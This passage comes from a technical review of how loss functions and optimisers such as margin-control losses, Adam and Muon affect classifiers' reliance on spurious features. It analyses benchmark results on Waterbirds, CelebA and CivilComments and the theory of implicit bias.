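- **Damped loss:** $\ell\big(m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ is a temperature that sets the scale.
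- **Stitched loss:** $\ell(m)$ for margins up to $u$ and $\ell(2u - m)$ for larger ones, so the curve is a mirror image of itself around $u$.
- **Log penalty:** $\ell(m) + \lambda \log(1 + f^2)$.
- **Squared-output penalty:** $\ell(m) + \lambda f^2$, also called spectral decoupling.

The threshold of the damped loss takes some working out. With $v = m/T$, the input to log-loss is $Tv/(1 + e^v)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

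$$e^v(v - 1) = 1, \qquad v \approx 1.278$$

At this point $1 + e^v = v/(v-1)$, so the input equals $T(v-1) \approx 0.278T$. The loss is lowest at a margin of $1.278T$, where the input to log-loss peaks at $0.278T$. Puli and colleagues write that the minimum occurs at a margin of $0.278T$, but that is the height of the peak. The version in their appendix has the right constant because it multiplies the output by 1.278 to put the peak at an output of 1.

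The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes a margin upwards, with $T = 1$, $u = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Negative values mean that training reduces the margin.

| Loss | Best margin | Push at −4 | At 0 | At 2 | At 4 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | none | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Damped | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.025 | −0.001 |
| Stitched | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
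| Log penalty | 2.65 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Squared-output penalty | 1.18 | 1.78 | 0.50 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −1.60 |

All four losses correct confident errors at least as strongly as log-loss does, so controlling margins doesn't require giving up that advantage. They differ much more at large margins. The stitched loss and the squared-output penalty strongly reduce a margin of 8, but the damped loss hardly reduces it, so it has to keep margins from getting that large.

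The squared-output penalty is older than the idea of margin control. *Gradient Starvation* proposed it as a replacement for weight decay, to stop features from interfering with one another's learning. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives a simpler interpretation for linear models. On data with mean zero, training with this penalty is equivalent to whitening the data, so that they vary equally in every direction, and then fitting a logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights.

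The squared-output penalty for using a feature therefore depends on how much the feature contributes to the output, not on how large a weight it needs. Making the spurious feature ten times as large greatly reduces the weight-decay penalty for using it, but not the squared-output penalty. Using the squared-output penalty thus removes one of the two advantages that the spurious feature has in the max-margin argument. The other advantage is that the model can memorise the exceptions, and the penalty prevents this only if memorisation is hard enough.

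### Results on the three benchmarks

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA with the Adam optimiser, and a pretrained BERT on the text dataset CivilComments with AdamW. In all three datasets, more than 75% of examples belong to one class, and they worried that a single target margin would make the network fit that class well and the other poorly. So they gave each class its own setting. For the squared-output penalty, they replaced $f^2$ with $(f - \gamma_y)^2$, where the target $\gamma_y$ depends on the label.

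They chose the settings and the stopping epoch once by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and once by the average of the two classes' accuracies, which doesn't. They reasoned for the second method that when a stable feature is perfect, the most accurate classifier should rely on it. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two random seeds, with the first method's result before the slash and the second's after it.

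| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
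| Squared-output penalty | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beat default ERM on every dataset, whether or not group labels were available for tuning. With group labels, margin control clearly beat the two-stage methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, only on Waterbirds. Without them, it beat both methods on all three datasets. The two-stage methods depend on a first model that relies on the spurious feature, which is hard to verify without group labels. Correct-n-Contrast was also at some disadvantage on Waterbirds, because its published results use an unusually large weight decay for the first model, while Puli and colleagues required both stages to use the same value.

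Two seeds are very few, especially for CelebA, where default ERM had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Its two runs must therefore have differed by at least 13 points, which is more than the squared-output penalty's 8.6-point advantage. The Waterbirds results are more convincing because the standard deviations are mostly between 1 and 3 points and all four losses improve on ERM by at least 5 points.

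Margin control also had more settings to choose from than default ERM. On the image datasets, default ERM had eight combinations of step size and weight decay. The damped loss had 24 combinations, the stitched loss 56 and each penalty 96. Picking the best of more runs tends to give a better result, but this can't explain all of margin control's advantage, because Just Train Twice had 72 combinations on Waterbirds and still scored 7 points below the damped loss.

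The class-dependent settings are a more serious problem for the comparison. They treat the rarer class differently, which default ERM could not do. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) kept ordinary log-loss but sampled both classes equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 67.5%. Puli and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points on the same dataset, so much of that improvement could come from class balance rather than equal margins. ERM with class-dependent targets or weights would have been a better baseline.

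Independent evidence on these losses is limited. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) tested the squared-output penalty on images with a strong dominant feature. The penalty increased accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over weight decay, almost to the level of networks trained without the spurious correlation. However, its simple form did not help, and a second form worked only after extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) re-implements five methods for correcting spurious reliance, but none is a margin-control loss. It finds that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation set contains few leftover examples, which would affect the 2021 results in practice.

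### How far tuning alone can go

Idrissi and colleagues also started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, but searched more widely for good settings. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of step size, weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times. Like Puli and colleagues in their first set of results, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

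| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ERM, Puli and colleagues | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| Squared-output penalty, Puli and colleagues | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| Default ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| ERM with equal sampling of classes, Idrissi and colleagues | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 |
| ERM on equal-sized groups, Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 |

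On Waterbirds, their ordinary ERM beat every margin-control result. The two ERM baselines differ by 14.7 points, more than the 9.7 points that the squared-output penalty adds to the weaker one. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* argues that a benchmark is useful for testing a mitigation method only if ordinary ERM fails on it, but how badly ERM fails on Waterbirds evidently depends on how it is tuned.

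The experiments differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to tuning. For images, Idrissi and colleagues used SGD and trained on Waterbirds for 360 epochs, while Puli and colleagues used Adam and trained for 100. Margin control might improve the stronger baseline too, but until someone tests this, the Waterbirds gains show only that it improves a mediocre ERM run.

The case for margin control is stronger when group labels are missing. The worst-group accuracy of Idrissi and colleagues' ERM fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets when they tuned it without group labels. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that default ERM exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations of step size and weight decay, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they used group labels to re-tune each loss's own settings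 for every combination. Still, a method that works over a wide range of settings is valuable when there is no good way to choose them.

Puli and colleagues' view that large step sizes and weight decay imitate margin control is based on two default ERM runs on CelebA. In the better run, with a step size of $10^{-4}$, log-loss was about 0.4 in both groups, which is the loss of an example with a margin of 0.71. The other run, with a step size of $10^{-5}$, had a higher loss in the leftover group than in the shortcut group. Puli and colleagues attribute the difference to larger values of both settings, but their plot's legend gives a weight decay of 0.1 for both runs, so the comparison isolates the step size.

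Any model that relies less on gender will tend to have similar losses for blond men and blond women, whatever made it rely less. Similar losses therefore don't show that controlling margins caused the improvement. Distinguishing cause from effect would require changing the margins directly while keeping the step size fixed.

### Another explanation for large step sizes

A much larger study of step size supports a different mechanism. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network with a wide range of step sizes, usually until the network classified every training example correctly. Larger steps consistently reduced reliance on the spurious feature. For a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of Coloured MNIST, accuracy on test data without the correlation ranged from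 68.3% to 91.5%, depending on the step size. For a ResNet-50 on pairs of digits where the brighter digit was spurious, it ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%. The effect was much smaller for a pretrained transformer on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

Their explanation is that large steps make the outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on the spurious feature. The network then misclassifies the leftover group very confidently, so that group dominates the loss and pushes the network away from the spurious feature. A two-class example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 2.5% of examples are in the leftover group, as in their Coloured MNIST data, and the model uses only the spurious feature.

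| Size of every margin | Leftover group's share of the loss | Leftover group's share of the total push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3.66 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

With very small steps, the spurious contribution would stop growing at 3.66, where the two groups push equally hard. A large step can overshoot this point, after which the leftover group pushes harder. That group's share of the push rises more slowly than its share of the loss because no example can push with a strength greater than 1. Barsbey and colleagues argue from the loss, so they somewhat overstate the effect but get its direction right.

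This is nearly the opposite of Puli and colleagues' explanation, in which unstable steps keep the outputs small. Barsbey and colleagues tested that explanation by dividing the average loss in the shortcut group by the average loss in the leftover group. If large steps made margins more uniform, they should bring this ratio closer to 1. On Coloured MNIST the ratio was 0.0039 with small steps and 0.0034 with large ones, and on the digit pairs it was 0.0095 with small steps and 0.0000074 with large ones. Large steps therefore moved the ratio further from 1 on both datasets, though only slightly on Coloured MNIST.

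The test is a fair response to Puli and colleagues, who used similar losses as evidence themselves, but it isn't a good measure of how uniform the margins are. At large margins, log-loss is about $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so the ratio of the two groups' losses depends on the difference between their margins. Doubling all the outputs doubles that difference without changing any predictions. If large steps produce larger outputs, the ratio can fall even when the margins become more uniform relative to their size. The CelebA run also stopped at a loss of 0.4, far earlier than most of these networks.

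Barsbey and colleagues also tried focal loss, which provides better evidence that margins need not be equal. Focal loss multiplies log-loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so examples that the model already classifies well count for less. It has no target margin because it always falls as the margin grows. With a suitable $\gamma$, it still reached 91.8% on Coloured MNIST, close to the 92.2% reached with the best step size in the same comparison. It helped less on a dataset that pairs digits with photographs, where it reached 40.4% against 47.5% for the best step size. Focal loss, large steps and margin control all reduce the relative influence of examples that the model already classifies confidently, and this may matter more than whether the margins end up equal.

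The benefit of large steps also appeared early in training. On CIFAR-10, which has no deliberate spurious feature, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 after 1,000 steps kept almost all of the improvement in accuracy. This suggests that early training can matter more than the limit in the max-margin theorem. Larger steps usually also reduce the training loss in fewer steps, so these results are hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between fast learning and low reliance on spurious features.

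### Logit regularisation and stable features of uneven strength

Margin control is a form of logit regularisation, where logits are a classifier's raw outputs. The best-known form is label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct label a probability somewhat below 1. Beck and colleagues study convex penalties of this kind, including the squared-output penalty. With these penalties, the outputs cluster around a finite target instead of growing without limit.

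A linear model usually can't put every example exactly on the target, so its weights make the cluster as tight as possible relative to its mean. For Gaussian data, or when the loss is quadratic, Beck and colleagues prove that the weights then point in the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the inputs multiplied by their labels and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from 1936. The direction hardly depends on the form or strength of the penalty. Beck and colleagues saw this in a linear classifier trained on fixed features from a ResNet-18, where accuracy rose once they added a penalty and then stayed almost flat as they made it stronger.

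They also found that a weak penalty can take a long time to work. In one experiment with 0.7 coordinates per example, the classifier first overfitted as if there were no penalty, and only later learned to classify new examples perfectly. The delay grew without limit as the penalty approached zero. A weak margin-control loss could therefore look useless in a short training run.

Fisher's formula shows a weakness of equal margins that does not appear in Theorem 2, which assumes that the stable feature always has the same strength. In practice, some photographs show a bird more clearly than others. Let the stable feature be $ya$, where the strength $a$ is 0.4 for half the examples and 1.6 for the rest, so the feature still determines the label. Let the spurious feature match the label 90% of the time, with no noise and unlimited data.

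Multiplied by the label, the stable feature has mean 1 and variance 0.36, and the spurious feature has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. Fisher's direction therefore gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8. The squared-output penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ leads to similar weights, about 0.61 and 0.46. The resulting margins are:

| | Strong stable feature | Weak stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut group | 1.43 | 0.70 |
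| Leftover group | 0.51 | −0.22 |

The classifier gets half of the leftover group wrong, even though the stable feature alone would classify everything correctly. It uses the spurious feature because this raises the margins of most of the weak examples towards the target. The max-margin solution on the same data has weights of 2.5 and 0. Gradient descent on plain log-loss would eventually classify every example correctly, but more training or more data would not help the penalised model.

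In general, if $\alpha$ is the share of examples in the shortcut group and the strength of the stable feature has mean 1 and variance $\tau^2$, Fisher's direction gives

$$\frac{\text{spurious weight}}{\text{stable weight}} = \frac{(2\alpha - 1)\,\tau^2}{4\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the two weights are equal when the standard deviation $\tau$ is about 0.46. A neural network may avoid the problem by learning to respond equally to faint and clear birds, which a linear model can't do. Experiments would have to show whether it does so before it starts to use the background, and Beck and colleagues' theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

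### Mislabelled and ambiguous examples

Wrong labels also break the assumption behind equal margins. If a classifier that uses only stable features gives correctly labelled examples a margin of $b$, it gives a mislabelled example $-b$. With fewer coordinates than examples, generally no linear classifier can then make all the margins equal. A model that can memorise may still equalise them, but only by learning the wrong labels individually.

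What happens with plenty of data depends on whether the errors are related to the spurious feature. Let $p$ be the probability that the label is $+1$ for a given input. A model that can learn any function, trained with the squared-output penalty, produces the output $f$ that satisfies

$$p = \sigma(f) + 2\lambda f$$

If the errors are unrelated to the spurious feature, both $p$ and $f$ depend only on the stable feature. Ambiguous examples get outputs closer to zero, so margins are no longer equal, but using the spurious feature still would not help the model.

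Margin control can be expected to help only when the spurious feature is redundant. If the feature carries information about the noisy label, the model will use it. In the original Coloured MNIST, when colour and shape conflict, the label suggested by colour is right about 65% of the time. The penalty makes the model less confident, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the formula still gives an output of about 0.34 towards that label, so the prediction follows the colour.

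CelebA seems to have a moderate amount of label noise. Puli and colleagues used the damped loss to train a classifier on 5,000 CelebA images with equal group sizes, where gender no longer predicted hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy was 89%, and its errors included many pictures of blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control still improved on default ERM in the full dataset, so it doesn't need perfect labels. But Puli and colleagues didn't vary the amount of noise or check whether the labelling errors were more common for one gender, so we can't tell from this result how much noise these losses can tolerate.

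## How Adam and Muon change which solution is reached

Margin control changes the loss and keeps the usual optimiser. One can instead keep log-loss and change the optimiser. The new optimiser may learn features in a different order, and it may approach a different classifier if training continues indefinitely. These two changes can have opposite effects on reliance on a spurious feature. On the linear data of Puli and colleagues, Adam's first step gives the spurious feature a much smaller head start than gradient descent does, but the classifier Adam approaches can rely on that feature far more.

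### The update rules

Let $G$ be the gradient of the average loss with respect to a weight matrix $W$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. Four of the methods use only the current gradient:

- Gradient descent subtracts $\eta G$.
- Normalised gradient descent first divides $G$ by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so every step has the same length.
- Sign descent replaces each entry of $G$ with its sign, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\eta$.
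- Spectral gradient descent computes the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits $G$ into separate components and lists their strengths, the singular values, in $\Sigma$. It then subtracts $\eta UV^\top$, which contains the same components, all with strength 1.

Adam keeps running averages for each weight. At every step it

1. updates an average of recent gradients, $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g$;
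2. updates an average of their squares, $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$;
3. rescales both to correct for their starting value of zero, which gives $\hat m$ and $\hat v$;
4. subtracts $\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)$, where the stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

On Adam's first step, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so without $\epsilon$ the update is $g/|g|$, the sign of the gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam equals sign descent on every step if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero. This is why theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam.

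Muon approximates spectral descent with momentum, because a singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, give its default steps:

1. Update the average gradient, $M \leftarrow 0.95M + 0.05G$.
2. Mix in the current gradient again, $N = 0.95M + 0.05G$.
3. Divide $N$ by its Euclidean length plus $10^{-7}$, so that no singular value exceeds 1.
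4. Apply a matrix polynomial five times, each time turning every singular value $s$ into $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$.
5. Subtract $\eta$ times the result.

A small example shows how the methods differ:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{sign}(G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of $G$ are 4 and 2. Spectral descent makes both equal to 1, whereas sign descent turns them into 2 and 0, losing the weaker component. Muon first scales them to 0.89 and 0.45, and five rounds of its polynomial then produce 0.69 and 1.11. These values are only roughly 1, but the polynomial strongly amplifies weak components. A component whose singular value is 1% of the gradient's length ends up with a singular value of 0.70.

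### Each method has its own margin

On separable data with log-loss, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest Euclidean norm. Sign descent and spectral descent approach similar solutions, but with different norms. The norm for sign descent is the largest coordinate in absolute value, and the norm for spectral descent is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

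The next table shows the resulting weights for a dataset with a single positive example. The input is either the vector $(2, 1)$ or, in an example from Wu and colleagues, a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1. For the matrix, the table gives the diagonal weights.

| Method | Norm | Vector input | Matrix input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20 |
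| Sign descent, Adam without $\epsilon$ | Largest coordinate | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Spectral descent | Spectral | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.33 |

All of these weights give a margin of 1. For a vector, the spectral norm is the same as the Euclidean norm, so spectral descent behaves differently from gradient descent only when the weights form a matrix.

The reason for these limits is easiest to see for sign descent. No weight can move by more than $\eta$ in one step, so after $T$ steps from zero the largest weight is at most $T\eta$. Among all steps within this per-step limit, the sign step reduces the loss fastest to first order. Let $\gamma$ be the largest value that the smallest margin can take when no weight exceeds 1. Once the model fits the training set, the smallest margin grows by about $\gamma\eta$ per step, so its ratio to the largest weight approaches $\gamma$, the best possible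 value. The same argument works for spectral descent, with the spectral norm in place of the largest weight.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves the result for Adam with two classes, ignoring $\epsilon$. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends it to several classes and also covers sign descent and spectral descent. It proves that, for suitably decreasing step sizes, the gap to the best margin shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ for sign and spectral descent and $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For plain gradient descent, the gap shrinks only like $1/\log t$. If the constants were all 1, reducing the gap to 0.01 at these rates would take 10,000 steps for sign and spectral descent, a million for Adam and about $10^{43}$ for plain gradient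 descent.

Speed could matter for spurious features because a method that approaches its limit sooner also picks up the faults of that limit sooner. But faster convergence doesn't in itself imply a different solution. Normalised gradient descent also has the $t^{-1/2}$ rate, and its limit is the ordinary max-margin solution.

### The disagreement over Adam

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about Adam in *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They found that Adam, like gradient descent, favours a large Euclidean margin in networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Their later paper, *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, has a similar result for linear models.

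Both results depend on $\epsilon$ being positive. Gradients vanish as the loss approaches zero, so $\sqrt{\hat v}$ eventually becomes much smaller than $\epsilon$. Adam then divides every coordinate by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues replied that training rarely lasts that long. They ran Adam for a million steps on 50 random examples with 50 coordinates each, once with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and once with $\epsilon = 0$. Both runs approached the best largest-coordinate margin rather than the best Euclidean margin. The dataset was the one, out of ten, for which they found the largest difference between the two solutions.

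*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) showed that the two sides describe different stages of the same run. If the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps of order $\log(1/\epsilon)^2$, which is about 340 for $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The classifier turns towards the Euclidean solution much later, because by then its weights are large and the updates are small. The number of steps this takes grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. The paper doesn't determine that power, but if it were 2, the turn would take on the order of $10^{16}$ steps. The largest-coordinate margin is therefore the relevant one for Adam for most practical purposes.

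These results assume that each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, run one example at a time, approaches the Euclidean max-margin solution instead. Signum (sign descent with momentum) still approaches the largest-coordinate max-margin solution at any batch size.

Similarly, Wu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with Muon approaches the Euclidean solution, not the spectral one, if the number of polynomial rounds is fixed and the stability constant is positive. Each round multiplies tiny singular values by about 3.4445, so five rounds multiply them by about 485. The update is therefore nearly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, once the gradient is much smaller than the stability constant of $10^{-7}$. With the default settings, this happens when the gradient's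 length is around $10^{-10}$.

The proof for log-loss without momentum also requires a step size below about $8 \times 10^{-10}$ for inputs of length 1, far smaller than those used in practice. This condition may be stricter than necessary, because the loss surface is extremely flat at that stage. Like the Euclidean limit for Adam, this limit probably matters only in extremely long runs. For exact spectral descent, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin theory to some neural networks.

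*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly to relying on these limits, because engineers often stop training early and a large margin in some norm doesn't guarantee good results on new data. To understand ordinary runs, we also need to know what each method learns first.

### One component at a time, or all at once

A two-layer linear network computes $VUx$, where $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer. Suppose fitting the training data requires a matrix with several components of strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and let $\sigma_k$ be how much of component $k$ the network has learned. Dragutinović and colleagues derive how $\sigma_k$ grows under squared error and very small steps, assuming uncorrelated inputs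 of equal variance and tiny initial weights that already line up with the components.

Under gradient descent, each component then follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt} = 2\sigma_k(s_k - \sigma_k)$$

This gives an S-shaped curve that takes time proportional to $1/s_k$, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the initial weights. Under spectral descent, every unfinished component grows at the same rate in both layers. After time $t$ each layer has strength $t$ in that component, so the product is

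$$\sigma_k = \min(t^2, s_k)$$

and the component is complete at $t = \sqrt{s_k}$.

Suppose a strong component has $s = 4$, a weak one has $s = 1$, and gradient descent starts with 0.001 of each. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so we can compare the order in which the two methods learn the components, but not the absolute times.

| Time | Gradient descent, strong | Gradient descent, weak | Spectral descent, strong | Spectral descent, weak |
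|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

Gradient descent finishes learning the strong component before it has learned much of the weak one. Spectral descent learns both at the same rate until $t = 1$, when the weak one is complete, and finishes the strong one at $t = 2$. If the strong component were a spurious feature and the weak one a stable feature, stopping gradient descent at $t = 2$ would give a model that relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. If the roles were reversed, gradient descent stopped early would learn little of the spurious feature, while spectral descent would learn it as fast as the stable one.

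Gradient descent is slow here because of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss would still fall in some direction. In this network, the gradient for a component in one layer is multiplied by that component's strength in the other layer. If both strengths are close to zero, both gradients are too, however useful the component would be. Training therefore stalls at the start, when the strengths are near zero, and again after the network learns the strong component. The loss curve plateaus both times.

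The weak component starts with a strength of $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.03$ in each layer, so its gradient is also about 0.03. Spectral descent raises this to 1, roughly a thirtyfold increase. Starting with a thousandth as much of the component would double the time gradient descent needs to learn half of it, from 3.5 to 6.9, but would hardly affect spectral descent. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute Muon's speed to avoiding saddle points in this way, which also means that it no longer learns components one by one.

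A further calculation suggests that faster learning doesn't always have this drawback. In this model the gradients of the two layers have the same length, so normalised gradient descent follows the same path as gradient descent at a different pace. When only the weak component remains to be learned, normalising makes its small gradient as long as any other, which removes the second plateau. Normalised gradient descent learns both components almost completely by about $t = 2.8$, compared with 2 for spectral descent, and still finishes the strong one first. Most of the gain in speed therefore comes from keeping steps from shrinking near saddle points, while spectral descent changes the order because it gives all components the same strength.

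Vasudeva and colleagues show that the pattern also holds with one layer, where spectral descent learns all components at the same rate and gradient descent favours the dominant ones. On their data both methods end at the same solution, so any difference in performance is temporary. Extra layers speed up spectral descent and bring the times at which it finishes learning each component closer together. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in linear attention, a simplified version of the transformer layers that process the input through several parallel units called heads. Gradient descent learns the heads one at a time, while spectral descent learns them all at once.

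Adam is harder to analyse in this way because it treats each weight separately, which can mix the components. But in a simplified network with diagonal weight matrices, sign descent follows the same path as spectral descent.

Because spectral descent treats all components equally, it still takes a full step along a component that is almost fully learned, even though what remains of that component's gradient may be mostly noise. Dragutinović and colleagues observed the resulting oscillations in simulations, and adding momentum did not remove them.

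### The limits on the linear data

In the linear data of Puli and colleagues, the spurious feature is ten times as large as the stable one. The model has one output, so its weights form a vector and spectral descent has the same Euclidean limit as gradient descent. Adam and sign descent have a different limit.

Their limit depends on whether the spurious feature and the noise can separate the training data without the stable feature. If they can, we can improve a classifier that has a weight of 1 on the stable feature and 0 on everything else by adding a separating classifier built from the spurious feature and the noise, scaled so that none of its weights exceeds 1. This increases every margin while keeping the largest weight at 1, so the solution with the best largest-coordinate margin must use these extra features. If they can't separate the data, no such addition improves the smallest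 margin, and using the stable feature alone is optimal.

With 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the leftover group, separation becomes possible at about $d = 260$. The following estimates use the same min-max theorem as the earlier Euclidean calculation, but cap each weight.

| $d$ | Spurious share, Euclidean | Test accuracy, Euclidean | Spurious share, largest coordinate | Test accuracy, largest coordinate | Test accuracy in Puli and colleagues |
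|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 0.08 | 100% | 0.89 | 28% | below 40% |
| 800 | 0.52 | 51% | 0.91 | 36% | about 50%, with weight decay |

At $d = 300$, Adam's limit relies heavily on the spurious feature, while gradient descent's hardly does. The difference arises because Adam's limit is subject to a cap on each individual weight. For each unit of the cap, the stable feature can contribute at most 1, while the spurious feature can contribute 10. Because the cap applies to each weight separately, the classifier can also use all 298 noise coordinates to memorise exceptions without shrinking its other weights.

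This makes it more plausible that an adaptive optimiser explains the poor result at $d = 300$. If Puli and colleagues trained that model with Adam, it may have been approaching the solution that Adam favours. That solution's calculated accuracies are 84% in the shortcut group and 22% in the leftover group, not far from the reported 90% and 30%. Unfinished training with gradient descent could also explain the result. Training the same model with both optimisers and measuring both margins would show which explanation is correct.

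### The first step on the linear data

After one step of gradient descent, the spurious feature contributes 80 times as much to the output as the stable one. Sign descent moves both weights by $\eta$, so the spurious feature contributes $10\eta$ and the stable one $\eta$, a ratio of 10. Adam's first step gives the same result.

But sign descent also moves every noise weight by $\eta$, even though the noise gradients are tiny and arise only by chance. The next table shows the contributions after one step for $d = 300$ and 1,000 examples, in multiples of the stable feature's contribution.

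| Contribution to the output or margin | Gradient or spectral descent | Sign descent or Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 1 | 1 |
| Spurious feature | 80 | 10 |
| Noise, average increase in a training margin | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Noise, typical change for a new example | 0.5 | 17 |

After one step of sign descent, the model classifies about 47% of the leftover training examples correctly but only 30% of new leftover examples, because it has memorised some of the training examples. After one step of gradient descent, both figures are zero. Sign descent therefore weakens the spurious feature's head start but speeds up memorisation even more. With little noise or many more examples, the smaller head start could be an advantage.

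Spectral descent doesn't change the head start. The gradient of a single-output linear model is one row of numbers, so it has only one component. Setting that component's strength to 1 divides the whole gradient by its length, so the ratio between the spurious and stable contributions stays at 80. We therefore can't use this model to study what is special about Muon.

Slightly more complicated models can have the same limitation. A softmax classifier with two outputs has it because the gradients of its two rows are exact opposites. A single-output network with an extra linear layer also has it, because the gradient of its first layer still has only one component.

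Even having many classes may not be enough for spectral descent to change the balance between the stable and spurious features. Suppose both features consist of one indicator per class, all classes are equally common, and the spurious indicator is equally likely to point to any of the wrong classes. At the first step, the spurious feature's part of the gradient is then a multiple of the stable feature's part. Spectral descent rescales combinations of outputs, so it changes both parts in the same way and preserves their ratio.

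The example with strengths 4 and 1 assumed two separate components, but two features that predict the same label can belong to the same component. If the features in the linear data were in separate components, spectral descent would move their weights equally and the head start would be 10, as with sign descent. Nonlinear networks can separate features because their hidden units respond to different examples, but one would have to measure whether they do.

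## Experiments comparing SGD, Adam and Muon on spurious features

Experiments have given conflicting results about which optimiser produces models that rely least on spurious features. In two papers from 2025, models trained with Adam and Muon usually relied on them less than models trained with SGD. In 2026, Dragutinović and colleagues found a task on which SGD did better than both, and reversed the result by making the spurious feature brighter. The disagreement is about the effect of simplicity bias. Learning the dominant feature first harms a model if that feature is spurious, but may protect it if the feature is stable.

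### Adam against SGD

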